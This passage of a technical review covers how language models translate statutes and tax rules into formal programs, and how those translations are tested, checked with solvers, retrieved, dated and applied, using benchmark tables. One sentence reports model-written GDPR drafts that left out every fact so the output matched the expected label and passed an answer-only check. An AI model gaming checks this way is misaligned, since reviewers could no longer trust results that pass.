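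Han and colleagues compare this with ordinary self-debugging, in which the model sees the results of running its program and revises it freely. The table gives the share of 2025 returns with every box correct. In the second column, the model works out each return directly, without a program.

| Model | No program | Direct translation | Self-debugging | Law and Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% (66% with web search) | 95% | 100% | 100% |
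| GPT-5.5 | not given | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% (64% with web search) | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% (48% with web search) | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not given | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | not given | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's main result is that the full method reached 100%, compared with 66% for the best language model alone. Most of that gain comes from having the model write a program, since GPT-6's first program reached 95%. Self-debugging beat the proposed method for three models and matched it for three others. Only GPT-5.5 clearly needed the box-by-box repair.

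The percentages also do not fit a total of 51 returns. The figures of 95% and 52.5% match 38 and 21 out of 40, while those in the "no program" column fit a total of 50. Han and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the two columns cover different sets of returns, the comparison between them is only approximate.

Their figures for the 2024 tax year do fit a total of 51 returns, but they show a different pattern. GPT-6 got every return right by direct translation, and self-debugging lowered its score to 86.3%. Self-debugging also lowered Claude Opus 5.5 from 92.2% to 76.5%. Evidently, a program can come to fit a few sample returns better while fitting the instructions worse. GPT-5.5 scored 72.5% with self-debugging and only 35.3% with the proposed method, the reverse of its 2025 result. The main cause was an error in the refund box, which made every return with a refund wrong.

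The final test was not completely separate from the repairs either, because the repair prompt includes a note that the reference programs often round to whole dollars only when the input comes from TaxCalcBench. The note contains no answers, but it gives the model one of the test's conventions in advance.

### Why passing is not equivalence

A program can pass every test and still differ from the law in a case nobody tested. The sample returns covered 44% of the branches (the alternative paths that each "if" creates) in the tax programs, and the 51 final returns covered about 73%.

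A program can score 100% on a random sample of tax returns and still get others wrong. A program with an error rate of p has a (1 − p)⁵¹ chance of getting 51 random returns right. That chance is still 5% when p is 5.7%, or about one taxpayer in 18. Real test returns are not a random sample of taxpayers, which makes the true error rate harder to estimate.

Han and colleagues went further for 50 boxes, using Claude Code either to prove that Claude Opus 5.5's function and the reference function always agree or to find an input on which they differ. It proved 43 pairs equivalent and found differences in seven. One of the seven concerns a Virginia exemption for people aged 65 or over. Claude's function looked up the spouse's date of birth under `SpouseDOB`, but the label in the input was `SpouseDOB:`, with a colon. The program therefore never counted a spouse as 65 or over, an error that would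 not show up in any test with a younger spouse or no spouse.

Six of the seven differences were Claude's mistakes. The seventh was an error in the reference program, which gave some widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 where the instructions specify $200,000, so proving that another program is equivalent to the reference would not prove that it follows the instructions.

What the tests check matters as much as how many there are. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* reports that its translations of 13 US state data breach laws passed 89.4% of tests, with 21 tests for each sampled provision. The tests check whether the code recorded the right features, such as a permission, a condition or a cross-reference. The code stores the conditions themselves as English phrases, so a high score does not mean the program could decide whether a company must notify its customers.

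Tests written by the same model that wrote the program are weaker still. Shashank asked three models to write a checkout function for a shop. One rule made shipping free from $50, and another said that adding items must never lower the total. Under the shop's prices, a basket of $49.99 costs $54.98 with shipping and a basket of $50 costs $50, so the rules conflict. Each model identified the conflict, resolved it in its own way and wrote between 134 and 745 tests. Each program passed all of its model's tests but broke one of the rules. Across ten such tasks, anyone relying on the models' own tests would have approved all 33 violations.

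### Looking for contradictions

A solver can find a conflict like the one over shipping before anyone writes the program. However, checking only whether all the axioms can be true together misses many conflicts. For example, the solver returns SAT for the two axioms about students and disabled people, because both hold if no student is disabled.

A useful check therefore has to try combinations of conditions, which creates false alarms. A rule for married people and a rule for single people will conflict over someone who is both, unless another axiom excludes that case. Using an early definition of conflict, Shashank got dozens of false conflicts in a consistent hardware specification, because the definition covered situations that the specification correctly excluded. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes a system that adds background facts,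 such as that a flow rate cannot be negative, to exclude impossible cases.

Solvers can check contracts quickly. In *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025), a solver found every error that the researchers had planted in a contract, and each check took at most 30 milliseconds. One planted error made four compensation claims impossible to pay. Planted errors are probably easier to find than accidental ones, because the researchers know which kinds of error their checks cover.

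The hard part is deciding whether a contradiction comes from the translation or from the law itself. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* treats any contradiction among the encoded statutes as a translation fault and revises the encoding until the solver returns SAT. That is reasonable when the translation is wrong, but when the law itself conflicts, the revision favours one provision over another without flagging the conflict.

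### A conflict in the Internal Revenue Code

*Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages* (Lawsky, 2026) analyses a real conflict in section 121, the American tax exemption for profit on a home. Some people who sell before completing two years, for example because of a new job, can exempt profit up to a proportion of the normal limit. For couples, the section applies that proportion to the individual or the joint limit, "whichever is applicable", but doesn't make clear which limit applies.

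Suppose a husband has owned and lived in a house for years. His wife moves in when they marry, and they sell 12 months later because her job has moved. He has completed the required 24 months and she has completed half of them. The two readings give different limits:

- Separate limits: $250,000 + (12/24 × $250,000) = $375,000
- Joint limit: 12/24 × $500,000 = $250,000

On a profit of $375,000, the couple owe tax on nothing under the first reading and on $125,000 under the second.

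Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, tested whether language models could help find this conflict. GPT-4o found it with one of three prompts, and that prompt quoted the phrase "whichever is applicable". Attaching a Prolog version of the section did not change the score. The test used only three prompts and an old model, so it shows little about what current models can do.

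In the second half of the study, GPT-4o's Prolog ran but contained four errors. It encoded only one of the two readings and ignored two of the three time periods that determine the reduction. It also reduced the exemption even for people who had completed the full two years, and let one spouse's history count for both. None of these errors had produced a contradiction. The researchers found them when they had GPT-5 compare the code with Lawsky's own.

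After the corrections, the program reported a conflict whenever one spouse fell short of 24 months and none at 24 months or more. Yadamsuren and colleagues call this autonomous detection, which is too strong. The program searched for cases by itself, but people had already identified and encoded the two readings it compared. The test covered one section and one known conflict, so it is no evidence that the method would find unknown conflicts elsewhere in the Code.

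The size of the conflict also depends on the encoding, because the statute does not specify how to combine the spouses' periods under the joint reading. In the example, using the shorter period gives $250,000 and using the longer gives $500,000. Using the average gives $375,000, the same as the separate limits, which removes the conflict.

### Is the fault in the law or in the encoding?

The check starts with a specific case in which the axioms clash and the smallest group of axioms responsible. Solvers can supply both. A lawyer then follows the links from those axioms back to the provisions and decides the case from the text. If the text gives one answer, the encoding is wrong. For example, "Students do not qualify, but disabled students do" is clear, so if its two axioms clash, the translator left out the exception's priority over the general rule.

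When the provisions themselves seem to clash, lawyers have conventions for reconciling them. Marks (2026), reviewing Lawsky's article for *SSRN Review & Roundup*, lists several. A specific rule beats a general one, a later statute amends an earlier one, and an exception beats the rule it qualifies. Some apparent conflicts disappear when one provision sets a minimum. If one rule requires a payment of $10 and another a payment of $20, paying $20 satisfies both as long as the first means "at least $10". Encoding that first rule as "exactly $10" creates a contradiction that isn't in the source.

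These conventions do not help with section 121, because Congress enacted the whole section at once and neither provision is more specific. The next step is to check official guidance. The tax authorities have chosen the separate limits, so a program should do the same and cite the regulation as its source. Marks points out that this reading usually favours the taxpayer, so few people have standing to challenge it in court.

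A conflict is a fault in the law only if it remains after all these checks. Lawsky argues that programmers should not resolve such conflicts, because that is the job of Congress, the courts and the agencies. She recommends Catala partly because it makes the programmer set priorities between rules openly. An office handling a claim still has to decide it, so the practical course is to show an official both results and the words that cause the difference.

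Like most translation errors, a check that is always true never produces a contradiction, but a separate query can find it. The solver searches for a case in which the check is false, and if it returns UNSAT, the check excludes nobody.

### What experts see, and what they cost

Lawyers can catch errors of legal meaning that the other methods cannot detect. Nguyen and colleagues give an example from their work on the GDPR. A manufacturer hires an outside medical provider to run health checks on its machine operators. The provider may lawfully process the medical data, but the manufacturer's personnel department also wants the workers' anxiety scores and details of their medication. The generated rule treated the whole programme as one user of the data, so the provider's permission covered the personnel department as well. The draft was logically sound and had passed its automated checks, but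 a lawyer would object because data protection law requires each organisation and each purpose to be assessed separately.

The same reviewers found drafts in which the model had left out all the facts so that the program would return "false", matching the draft's label. These drafts would pass a check of the final answer.

Reviewers are much less reliable at working out what a formula does, as Wiles's missed errors showed. Many lawyers cannot read the code, and many programmers cannot judge the law. A lawyer who reads an English summary instead depends on its accuracy. Reviewers also disagree, but the GDPR project could not measure how often, because its six annotators each read different drafts. A legal expert then reviewed their decisions.

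The other limit is the time checking takes. Amrollahi and colleagues consider checking statutory translations by hand impractical at scale. If a lawyer spent ten minutes on each rule, one pass through a program of 500 rules, the size of the British Nationality Act program, would take about 83 hours. Having a second lawyer check every rule would double that, and amendments would need further checking. Han and colleagues report that Direct File, the American government's tax filing system, cost $16 million and took more than two years, though that money paid for far more than encoding rules.

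Experts use their time better when they judge cases instead of formulas, and they don't need to know logic to do it. Shashank's system turned the checkout problem into three questions for the shop: which rule is overridden at $50, which amount the $50 refers to, and how to round half a cent. For the heating grant, an official could be asked whether a 70-year-old homeowner whom the axiom accepts should get the money.

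The weakness is in how the cases are chosen. If the vocabulary has no predicate for tenancy, a generated case will not mention it, and the official will see only that the person is a woman of 70. Shashank's system also wrongly approved three of the 33 violations in the coding tasks. Both of its formal versions had interpreted an ambiguous phrase the same way, so there was no difference between them to show that the phrase needed clarifying.

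The entries in this table are judgements based on how each method works, not measured rates.

| Error | Round trip | Tests with known answers | Solver check for contradictions | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | Rarely | If someone in the tests fails only that condition | No | Usually, with the source alongside |
| Invented axiom | Rarely | If a test triggers it | Only if it clashes with another rule | Often, unless it looks familiar |
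| Wrong negation or quantifier | Sometimes | If a test has a mixed case, such as one benefit of two | Rarely | More easily from a case than from a formula |
| "Only if" read as "if" | Rarely | If someone meets that condition but fails another | Rarely | Often |
| Lost time limit | Rarely | If a test includes a late claim | No | Usually |
| Duty turned into fact | Rarely | If a test includes a breach | Yes, once the facts include a breach | Often |
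| Missing priority | Rarely, since it checks rules singly | If a test triggers both rules | Yes, in a case that triggers both | Sometimes |
| Two names for one concept | Rarely; a fixed vocabulary helps prevent it | If a test uses the second name | No | Rarely in a large rule base |
| Check that is always true | Rarely | If someone in the tests should fail it | Yes, with a separate query | Usually |
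| Legal meaning misunderstood | Rarely | If an expert supplied the answer | No | Yes, given the right expertise |
| Conflict in the law itself | No | No, since the expected answer assumes one reading | Yes, if the encoding keeps both sides | Yes, if the reviewer considers the right case |

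## Retrieving the axioms a question needs

A correct axiom helps only if the system finds it. Loading the whole rule base avoids this problem, but a system that searches needs high recall, meaning it returns every provision or axiom the case depends on. Most systems search by similarity to the question, which tends to find the main rule and miss the others the case depends on.

To see why, suppose the council has spread the rules for the invented heating grant over a long document, and a 67-year-old man who lodges with a family asks whether he can get help with his heating bills.

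| Rule | Source | Text | Axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Section 2 | Tenants aged 66 or over qualify for a heating grant if their home is inefficient. | tenant(x) ∧ aged66(x) ∧ inefficient(x) → grant(x) |
| 2 | Section 14 | "Tenant" means anyone who pays to occupy all or part of a dwelling. | paysToOccupy(x) → tenant(x) |
| 3 | Technical annex | A dwelling is inefficient if it scores 54 or less in the standard assessment. | score(x) ≤ 54 → inefficient(x) |
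| 4 | Section 31 | Nobody in full-time education may receive assistance under section 2. | student(x) → ¬grant(x) |
| 5 | Section 32 | Section 31 does not apply to disabled people. | disabled(x) → rule 4 does not apply |
| 6 | Section 40 | Tenants aged 66 or over may have a free parking permit. | tenant(x) ∧ aged66(x) → permit(x) |

An embedding search should find rule 1 easily, because it mentions heating. The definition in rule 2 and the technical standard in rule 3 are harder to find, because they share hardly any words with the question. Section 31 is harder still, because it depends on whether the man is studying for a degree. He has not mentioned this, and if he is, he has no reason to think it matters. The parking rule is useless to him but could easily rank above all of these, because it is about older tenants.

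De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, adds that similarity is symmetric, whereas legal dependence runs one way. His example is Article 150 of the Brazilian constitution. One of its sub-items lists religious entities and temples, but the ban on taxing them is in the text above it. A search about tax exemptions for churches can return the sub-item without the ban.

### Searching the source text

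The simplest method is to search the original passages and fetch the axioms that translators have linked to them. It works only as well as the passage search, which depends heavily on how the system divides and labels the text.

One common failure is retrieving the right kind of clause from the wrong document. Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, searched a pool of 362 documents for clauses in non-disclosure agreements, which are nearly identical apart from names and dates. Over 95% of the retrieved passages came from the wrong document. Adding a summary of the source document, about 150 characters long, to the start of every passage greatly reduced these errors. Summaries designed with legal experts to stress the differences between agreements worked less well than generic ones. A rule base covering the benefit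 schemes of fifty similar councils would probably have the same problem.

*StrucChunk* (Singh, Tripathi and Singh, 2026) divides the text along its legal structure. It keeps each section whole unless it is very long, puts the act, chapter and section number in front, and appends short summaries of up to three provisions that the section cites. On 501 questions about India's code of criminal procedure, the share with a relevant section among the first five results rose from 56% to 80%. On 3,730 questions about Thai financial law, written by other researchers, it rose from 59% to 86%. Most of the improvement came from dividing the text at section boundaries. The summaries of cited provisions added only 2.3% on the Thai questions that involved a cross-reference.

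The Indian result needs some caution. Singh and colleagues wrote the questions themselves with AI help, and some questions name the section they are about, which matches the label on the passage. The paper describes an independent check on the expected answers, but still gives the agreement rate as the placeholder "X/100". More importantly for formal rules, their measure counts a search as successful if it returns *any* relevant section, so a search that found section 2 of the heating rules but missed section 31 would get the full score.

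*CRAwLeR* (Jalocha and Michelsen, 2026) tests the harder case, in which the right passage makes sense only together with another passage it cites. One question asks when public art schools receive their subsidy for textbooks. The answer is in a paragraph that gives payment dates for the grant "referred to in paragraph 1" and mentions neither schools nor textbooks. The test has 158 questions about Danish legislation and 300 about Polish. It excludes any question that an ordinary keyword or embedding search could answer within its first ten results, so these searches fail on the whole test by design.

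Jalocha and Michelsen then had a language model read each document and write a short note on the context of every passage, which they added to the passage before indexing it. With these notes, the best search returned the right passage in its first ten results for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones. The quality of the notes mattered far more than the quality of the search. Using a weaker model to write the notes cut the Polish figure to 42%, while using a weaker embedding model left it at 59%. Some notes merely repeated the passage, and others described the wrong topic. The scores are also a little noisy, because about a fifth of the questions the researchers checked by hand were flawed.

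In most of the examined cases, a cited passage ranked above the passage with the answer. This is less of a failure than it looks, because a system needs both passages to answer properly. It could also use a list of which provisions cite which to find one passage from the other. Neither method in the study used such a list, although the software that built the test had already detected the citations.

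### Searching the rules themselves

A system can also embed the axioms and compare them directly with the question. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Factual Knowledge* on artificial rules they had written in both first-order logic and plain English. The table shows recall within the first ten results.

| Rules to search | Embedding search, logic | Embedding search, English | Keyword search, logic | Keyword search, English |
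|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 66% | 69% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 45% | 30% | 49% |
| 10,000 | 26% | 29% | 11% | 41% |

Searching English worked better than searching formulas in five of the six comparisons, which is a good reason to store a plain English description beside every formula and search that. But even in English, both kinds of search missed most of the needed rules when there were 10,000 to choose from.

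Real regulations are probably easier to search than these artificial rules, which deliberately defy common sense (one is that anyone who is happy will go to the forest). An embedding model cannot use ordinary associations between ideas to find such rules, whereas a real rule about heating grants usually mentions heating. The artificial rules better indicate how hard it is to retrieve definitions and exceptions, which often have no such association with the question.

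Searching repeatedly did not help much. Yu and colleagues tried two methods in which a model searches, reads the results and searches again, for up to four rounds. The collection had 10,000 rules, and they counted only as many results for each question as the question had needed rules. The two methods found 28% and 20% of the needed rules, while a single search with the same tools found about 22% on average. The researchers' own method, DynaRule, found 88%. It stores the rules as vectors inside a small language model, which learns to choose new rules before each reasoning step. However, the researchers had trained DynaRule on this benchmark and had not trained the other methods on it. DynaRule still answered only 57% of the questions correctly, or 50% when the rules were new to it.

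Strong models can answer without a search when the rule base is small enough. With all 1,000 rules in the prompt, GPT-5.5 averaged 73% on these questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 78%. Newer models would probably score higher. An agency with a few hundred axioms may therefore have little reason to risk a search that misses some of them.

### NeSy-RAG: passages first, then rules

Gann and Gertz combine the two kinds of search. Their system, NeSy-RAG, answers yes-or-no questions in four steps.

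1. An ordinary search returns some passages, and a language model discards the ones it judges irrelevant.
2. For each remaining passage, the system writes a Prolog module or reuses one from an earlier question. Every rule can therefore be traced to a single passage.
3. A second search looks inside the modules for rules that make a complete yes-or-no claim, such as `can_not_get_winter_fuel_payment`. It uses an embedding model that handles both text and code. The language model receives the ten closest rules and builds a Prolog query from those alone.
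4. Prolog runs the query and asks the user for each missing fact as it comes up. If the user cannot answer, the system tries both "true" and "false". If the result is the same either way, it gives that result. If not, it returns "more", meaning that the answer depends on something it does not know.

The last step avoids needless refusals to answer. A man of 50 cannot get the heating grant whether or not he is a student, so the system could tell him this without knowing his student status.

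The third step keeps the prompt short as the modules grow, because the model that writes the query never reads the rest of the code. The number of rules it received made little difference to accuracy, which was 60.0% with three rules, 61.1% with ten and 60.4% with twenty.

Plain retrieval with the same model (gpt-oss-20b) scored 42.8% on ShARC's 8,276 test questions and was also slower, taking 11.4 seconds a question against 7.4 for Gann and Gertz's system. But plain retrieval reached 53.7% with GPT-5 mini, a stronger model that Gann and Gertz did not try in their own system. Part of the gap also arose because plain retrieval often classified a relevant passage as irrelevant when it should have asked the user a question, and a better prompt might have fixed that without Prolog.

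NeSy-RAG's most common error was returning "more" when it already had enough facts to answer. It did this for 31% of the questions whose correct answer was yes, probably because the modules required facts that the rule did not. As a result, it got only 53% of the "yes" questions and 63% of the "no" questions right. It also made the opposite error, answering yes 17% of the time and no 15% of the time when a necessary fact was missing.

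Gann and Gertz argue that in law or medicine it is better to be too cautious than not cautious enough. That is reasonable if a caseworker takes over, but a claimant at home who has answered every question and still gets "more" has no answer.

Every question came with the correct passage and two random ones, so these scores do not reflect search failures. A random passage about fishing licences is easy to dismiss. A real search for married couple's allowance would return near misses such as marriage allowance, and might not return the right page at all. Gann and Gertz expected that more passages would not affect accuracy, since the model judges each one separately, but they did not test this. Their expectation seems doubtful, because every near miss is another chance for the model to accept the wrong rule.

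Every ShARC question also depends on a single passage, so the test never required combining a rule from one module with its exception from another. NeSy-RAG writes each module separately, so two modules may well use different predicate names for the same concept.

### Following dependencies

Once a system has found one relevant axiom, it can use shared predicates and citations to find the rest. Shared predicates lead from rule 1 to the definition of "tenant", even though section 2 does not cite section 14. A citation leads from section 31 to section 2, but the system needs to follow it backwards, because exceptions usually cite the rule they limit and the rule seldom mentions its exceptions.

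The procedure is short.

1. Start a list containing the predicate that the question asks about.
2. Take a predicate from the list. Fetch every axiom that concludes it or its negation, and every recorded exception to those axioms.
3. Add all the predicates in the conditions of the fetched axioms to the list, except those already looked up.
4. If no axiom concludes the predicate, check whether it is a fact that the user or an official record can supply. If it is, mark it as a fact to obtain. If not, report it as undefined.
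5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list is empty.

For the lodger's question, a similarity search only has to supply the starting point, `grant`. The procedure then runs as follows.

| Predicate looked up | Axioms fetched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `grant` | 1, 4 and 5 | Adds `tenant`, `aged66`, `inefficient`, `student` and `disabled` |
| `tenant` | 2 | Adds `paysToOccupy` |
| `aged66` | None | Known, since he is 67 |
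| `inefficient` | 3 | Adds `score` |
| `student` | None | Ask him |
| `disabled` | None | Ask him if he is a student |
| `paysToOccupy` | None | Ask him |
| `score` | None | Look it up in the home's energy assessment |

The system now has rules 1 to 5 and a list of the facts it needs. It never fetches the parking rule, because nothing in the list depends on `permit`. Prolog runs a similar search whenever it answers a question, but it can only use rules that someone has already loaded.

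If nobody had encoded the technical annex, `inefficient` would have no axiom, and the man could not be expected to know whether his home meets a technical standard. The procedure would report the predicate as undefined. A plain Prolog program would treat it as false and refuse him. A language model might guess. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found that models often answer questions about fire-safety regulations even when a provision they need is missing.

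A missing exception does not appear in this list. If section 31 were absent from the rule base, every remaining predicate would still have an axiom or a source of facts, so the procedure would finish normally and the system would approve the grant for a full-time student. An empty list therefore proves that the retrieved rules have all the definitions they use, but not that the system has all the exceptions. That depends on someone having encoded each exception and recorded which rule it limits.

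*A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) describes one way to keep that record. The system stores exceptions as separate rules that state which other rules they affect, in a graph that a program can query. Another set of rules determines whether an article applies at all, and can detect when the user's description of the situation is too vague.

The procedure also relies on consistent names. If one translator wrote `tenant` and another `renter`, the search for a definition would stop too early. `tenant` would be reported as undefined or, worse, the man would be prompted to say whether he is a tenant. He might well answer no because he is a lodger.

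There is little direct evidence on how much following dependencies improves answers. Singh and colleagues report that the Thai questions' creators tried adding cited provisions after the initial search and found no consistent improvement. In that experiment, the extra text went to a language model, and some of it may have distracted the model. Irrelevant axioms don't change a solver's conclusion, so extra material should do less harm there, provided the axioms are correct.

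*RuleTrek* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, could help settle the question because it tests retrieval and application separately. In one task, an agent searches files of rules and case documents, lists the rules that apply, and identifies how they depend on each other. In another, it receives a verified set of rules with their dependencies and works out the answer, so an agent that fails only the first task has a retrieval problem.

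### Finding the version that applied

All of these methods can still return the right provision in the wrong version. An amended article normally keeps its number and almost all of its wording. Article 219 of the French tax code, for example, set the standard rate of corporate tax at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026) point out in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* that such versions have nearly identical embeddings, so a retriever cannot tell them apart by similarity. If the index holds every version, a search for this year's tax rate may return one that Parliament has replaced, and if it holds only the current version, a search for the 2018 rate will return today's.

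As de Martim explains, an amending law often gives only the new words, so keeping old documents is not enough. An amendment to the heating rules might read "in section 2, for '66' substitute '68'", which makes no sense as an axiom by itself. Someone has to combine it with the original text and record the dates when each combined version was in force. Otherwise a language model has to reconstruct the old rule while answering. De Martim's test question is whether Brazil's constitution included a right to housing in 1999. It did not, because an amendment added the right in 2000, but a search that returns today's text would suggest that it did. Courts can also change a provision's meaning without changing its wording, so a complete record of versions needs to include some judgments.

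Always using the latest version would be wrong too. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) gives the example of a negligence case, in which the court has to judge a doctor by the medical knowledge of the time. Many legal rules must also be applied as they stood at the time. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses a German example in which a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. This was unlawful then but would have been lawful from 24 August of that year.

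Prior and colleagues therefore filter by date before searching. Their program extracts the date of the events from the question and removes every version that was not in force on that date. It then finds provisions either by embedding search or by having the language model choose from the statute's table of contents. They tested this on 113 questions for which the current law gives the wrong answer. The table shows how often another language model judged each model's conclusion fully correct.

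| Model | No retrieval | Web search | Date filter and embedding search | Date filter and table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |

The two ways of finding provisions performed about equally well, but accuracy dropped substantially when Prior and colleagues removed the date filter on part of the test. The filter therefore seems to matter more than the search method. Web search did much worse on events before late 2014 than on later ones, probably because search engines favour recent pages.

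Cymbler and colleagues report a much larger effect for French tax law. Across eleven models, accuracy was 3.0% without retrieval, 2.7% with the current version of the right article, and 98.3% with a search that selected the version by date. The researchers chose questions that no model could answer from memory and removed those whose answer was still in the current text, so the two low figures do not measure how often ordinary systems go wrong. The high figure is more informative and suggests that choosing the version is almost solved when the database has reliable dates and the question states a date. Finding the article was also fairly easy, since 84% of the questions gave its number.

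Real users don't always give an exact date. Prior and colleagues extract the date with a simple text pattern, which works for "March 3, 2017" but not for "the winter after my husband died". A question may also contain several dates, and the law determines which one counts.

A rule can come into force on one date and cover events from a different date, and De Martim recommends storing both. Suppose the council raises the minimum age for heating grants from 66 to 68, and the new rule comes into force in June but covers only bills dated October or later. Our lodger, who is 67, applies in November for help with a September bill. The old rule still decides his case, and he meets its age condition. A filter that used only the application date would select the new rule, and he would be wrongly refused.

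Jurisdiction needs the same treatment as dates, because a neighbouring council may have a grant with nearly the same wording but a different age limit. Each axiom should record both, and the system should exclude axioms that fail either test before comparing any wording. It also has to repeat the check for every definition and exception it fetches afterwards. Some of the German questions need an old version of one provision and the current version of another, so a system cannot load the whole statute as it stood on a single day if the statute's provisions take effect for different events.

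## Applying the axioms to the facts of a case

Once a system has the right axioms in the right version, a language model translates a person's account of their circumstances into facts, using the rule base's predicates, and their question into a query. A solver runs the query, and then a person or, more often, the model interprets the result as an answer. The verdict can be wrong even when the axioms are perfect, because the solver works only from the translated facts, not the original account.

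### One widow's tax bill

*DeonticBench*, a benchmark of 6,232 tasks about tax, baggage fees, housing and immigration, contains a typical case. Alice's husband Harold died in February 2016, and she kept up the house and lived there with their son. In 2017 she had a gross income of $236,422 and paid six farm workers $5,012 each. The task is to calculate how much tax she owes for 2017. The reference solution records the account as Prolog facts, some of which are shown below.

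```
died('Harold', 2016).
gross_income('Alice', 2017, 236422).
maintains_home('Alice', 2017).
not_remarried('Alice', 2017).
```

The query is `tax('Alice', 2017, Tax)`, where `Tax` is the unknown that Prolog solves for. Harold died within the previous two years and the other conditions hold, so Alice counts as a "surviving spouse" and pays the rates for married couples. Prolog applies those rates, adds a 6% employer's tax on the farm wages and returns $68,844.

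The account doesn't mention whether Alice has remarried. The reference solution assumes that she hasn't, as most readers would. If a model recorded only the stated facts, Prolog could not prove that Alice is a surviving spouse and would calculate her tax under a less favourable status without warning.

A missing fact can also help the taxpayer. Another tax program in the benchmark excludes dependants who file a joint return with a spouse, and it checks for a joint return using `\+`, which means "cannot be proved". If the account doesn't mention a joint return, the exclusion does not apply. An unstated fact costs Alice money under the earlier rule only because someone set up its predicates differently.

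A system that works from documents has no user to ask for missing facts. Boven and colleagues point out that higher courts often rely on facts established by a lower court without restating them, so a model that reads only the later judgment may lack facts that decided the case.

### Facts under the wrong predicate

The fixed vocabulary also causes errors when it lacks a term for a relevant fact. In *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2025) had a model translate US tax rules once, then had models express each new case in the resulting vocabulary. One taxpayer earned $33,408 and had four itemised deductions totalling $9,582. The vocabulary had no predicate for itemised deductions, so the model recorded her income and marital status but left out the deductions. The system consistently overestimated the tax owed by taxpayers with itemised deductions.

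With couples, the models often recorded that both people were married and filing jointly but omitted `hasSpouse`, the predicate that links them. The program could not add their incomes together without that link, and nothing in the vocabulary marked it as required.

The paper presents one example as good practice even though it contains an error. A woman earned $1,200 for work in jail and $5,320 after her release. The model recorded the first sum as her gross income and the second as her *adjusted* gross income. Both sums belonged in gross income, from which adjusted gross income is then calculated. The model still reached the right answer, zero tax, because her total income was below the standard deduction. At a higher income, the same mistake could change the tax owed.

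A solver can detect facts that contradict each other. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes a system that uses the smallest set of contradictory statements to decide which facts a model should extract again. That would not help with the woman's income, since the two wrong facts are consistent with each other. The system also repeats this process until the formulas can all be true or it has rejected every candidate provision, which could lead the model to extract facts that fit a provision better than they fit the account.

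### The wrong question, and the wrong reading of the answer

A query can also target the wrong quantity. The program for Alice has separate predicates for income tax, employer's tax and the total. A model that interpreted "how much tax" as income tax would query the first and get about $67,040, which is correct for income tax but $1,804 less than the total she owes.

The result may then need converting into an answer. *Imprompt* (2026), which tests a language for programming with prompts, found that a program's output is often not the kind of answer a tax question calls for. A function might return the amount of a standard deduction when the question was whether a statement about the tax code is true. The system then calls the model again to turn the amount into a yes or no, and this call can go wrong even when the calculation was correct. Wang and colleagues found, in work on contracts,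 that models can also misreport the result a solver would produce.

Some programs produce no result, for example because they contain a syntax error, exceed a time limit or call an undefined predicate. *DeonticBench* counts these abstentions as wrong answers, although in practice they do less harm than programs that run normally and return a wrong amount. Such wrong amounts made up a large share of the errors in the benchmark.

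### Translating the rules once or for every case

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) compares three ways to calculate tax. In the first, the model received the statutes and the case and answered in words. In the second, it translated both into Prolog. In the third, people had translated the statutes by hand, and the model translated only the case. For this it also received five similar cases with correct translations, which another model had picked from the other 99 cases.

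The test used 100 cases from SARA, a collection based on nine sections of the US tax code. Its creators had edited the sections to remove ambiguity, so open texture did not affect the results. Each cell gives the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Model | In words | Rules and case translated each time | Rules translated in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
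| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 / 78 / 0 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 78 / 18 / 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |

Translating everything for each case lowered the number of correct answers for every model except o3. Using rules written in advance raised that number for every model except DeepSeek-R1. Jurayj and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-R1 reasoned at length when it only had to copy a pattern. The last column combines expert rules with worked examples, so we cannot tell from this test how much each contributed.

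They also estimated what the errors would cost. Overstating someone's tax costs the amount overpaid. Understating it costs 20% of the shortfall, which is the actual US penalty, but only if the shortfall exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the tax due. An abstention costs $270, the average amount an American spends on filing, and any other outcome costs nothing.

On this measure, GPT-5 with rules written in advance cost $15.78 a case. Five abstentions account for $13.50 of that, and nine wrong answers account for the other $2.28, or $228 across all 100 cases. The figure for wrong answers seems too low, since the formula assigns no cost to a $4,000 underpayment, even though the taxpayer would still face a bill and interest.

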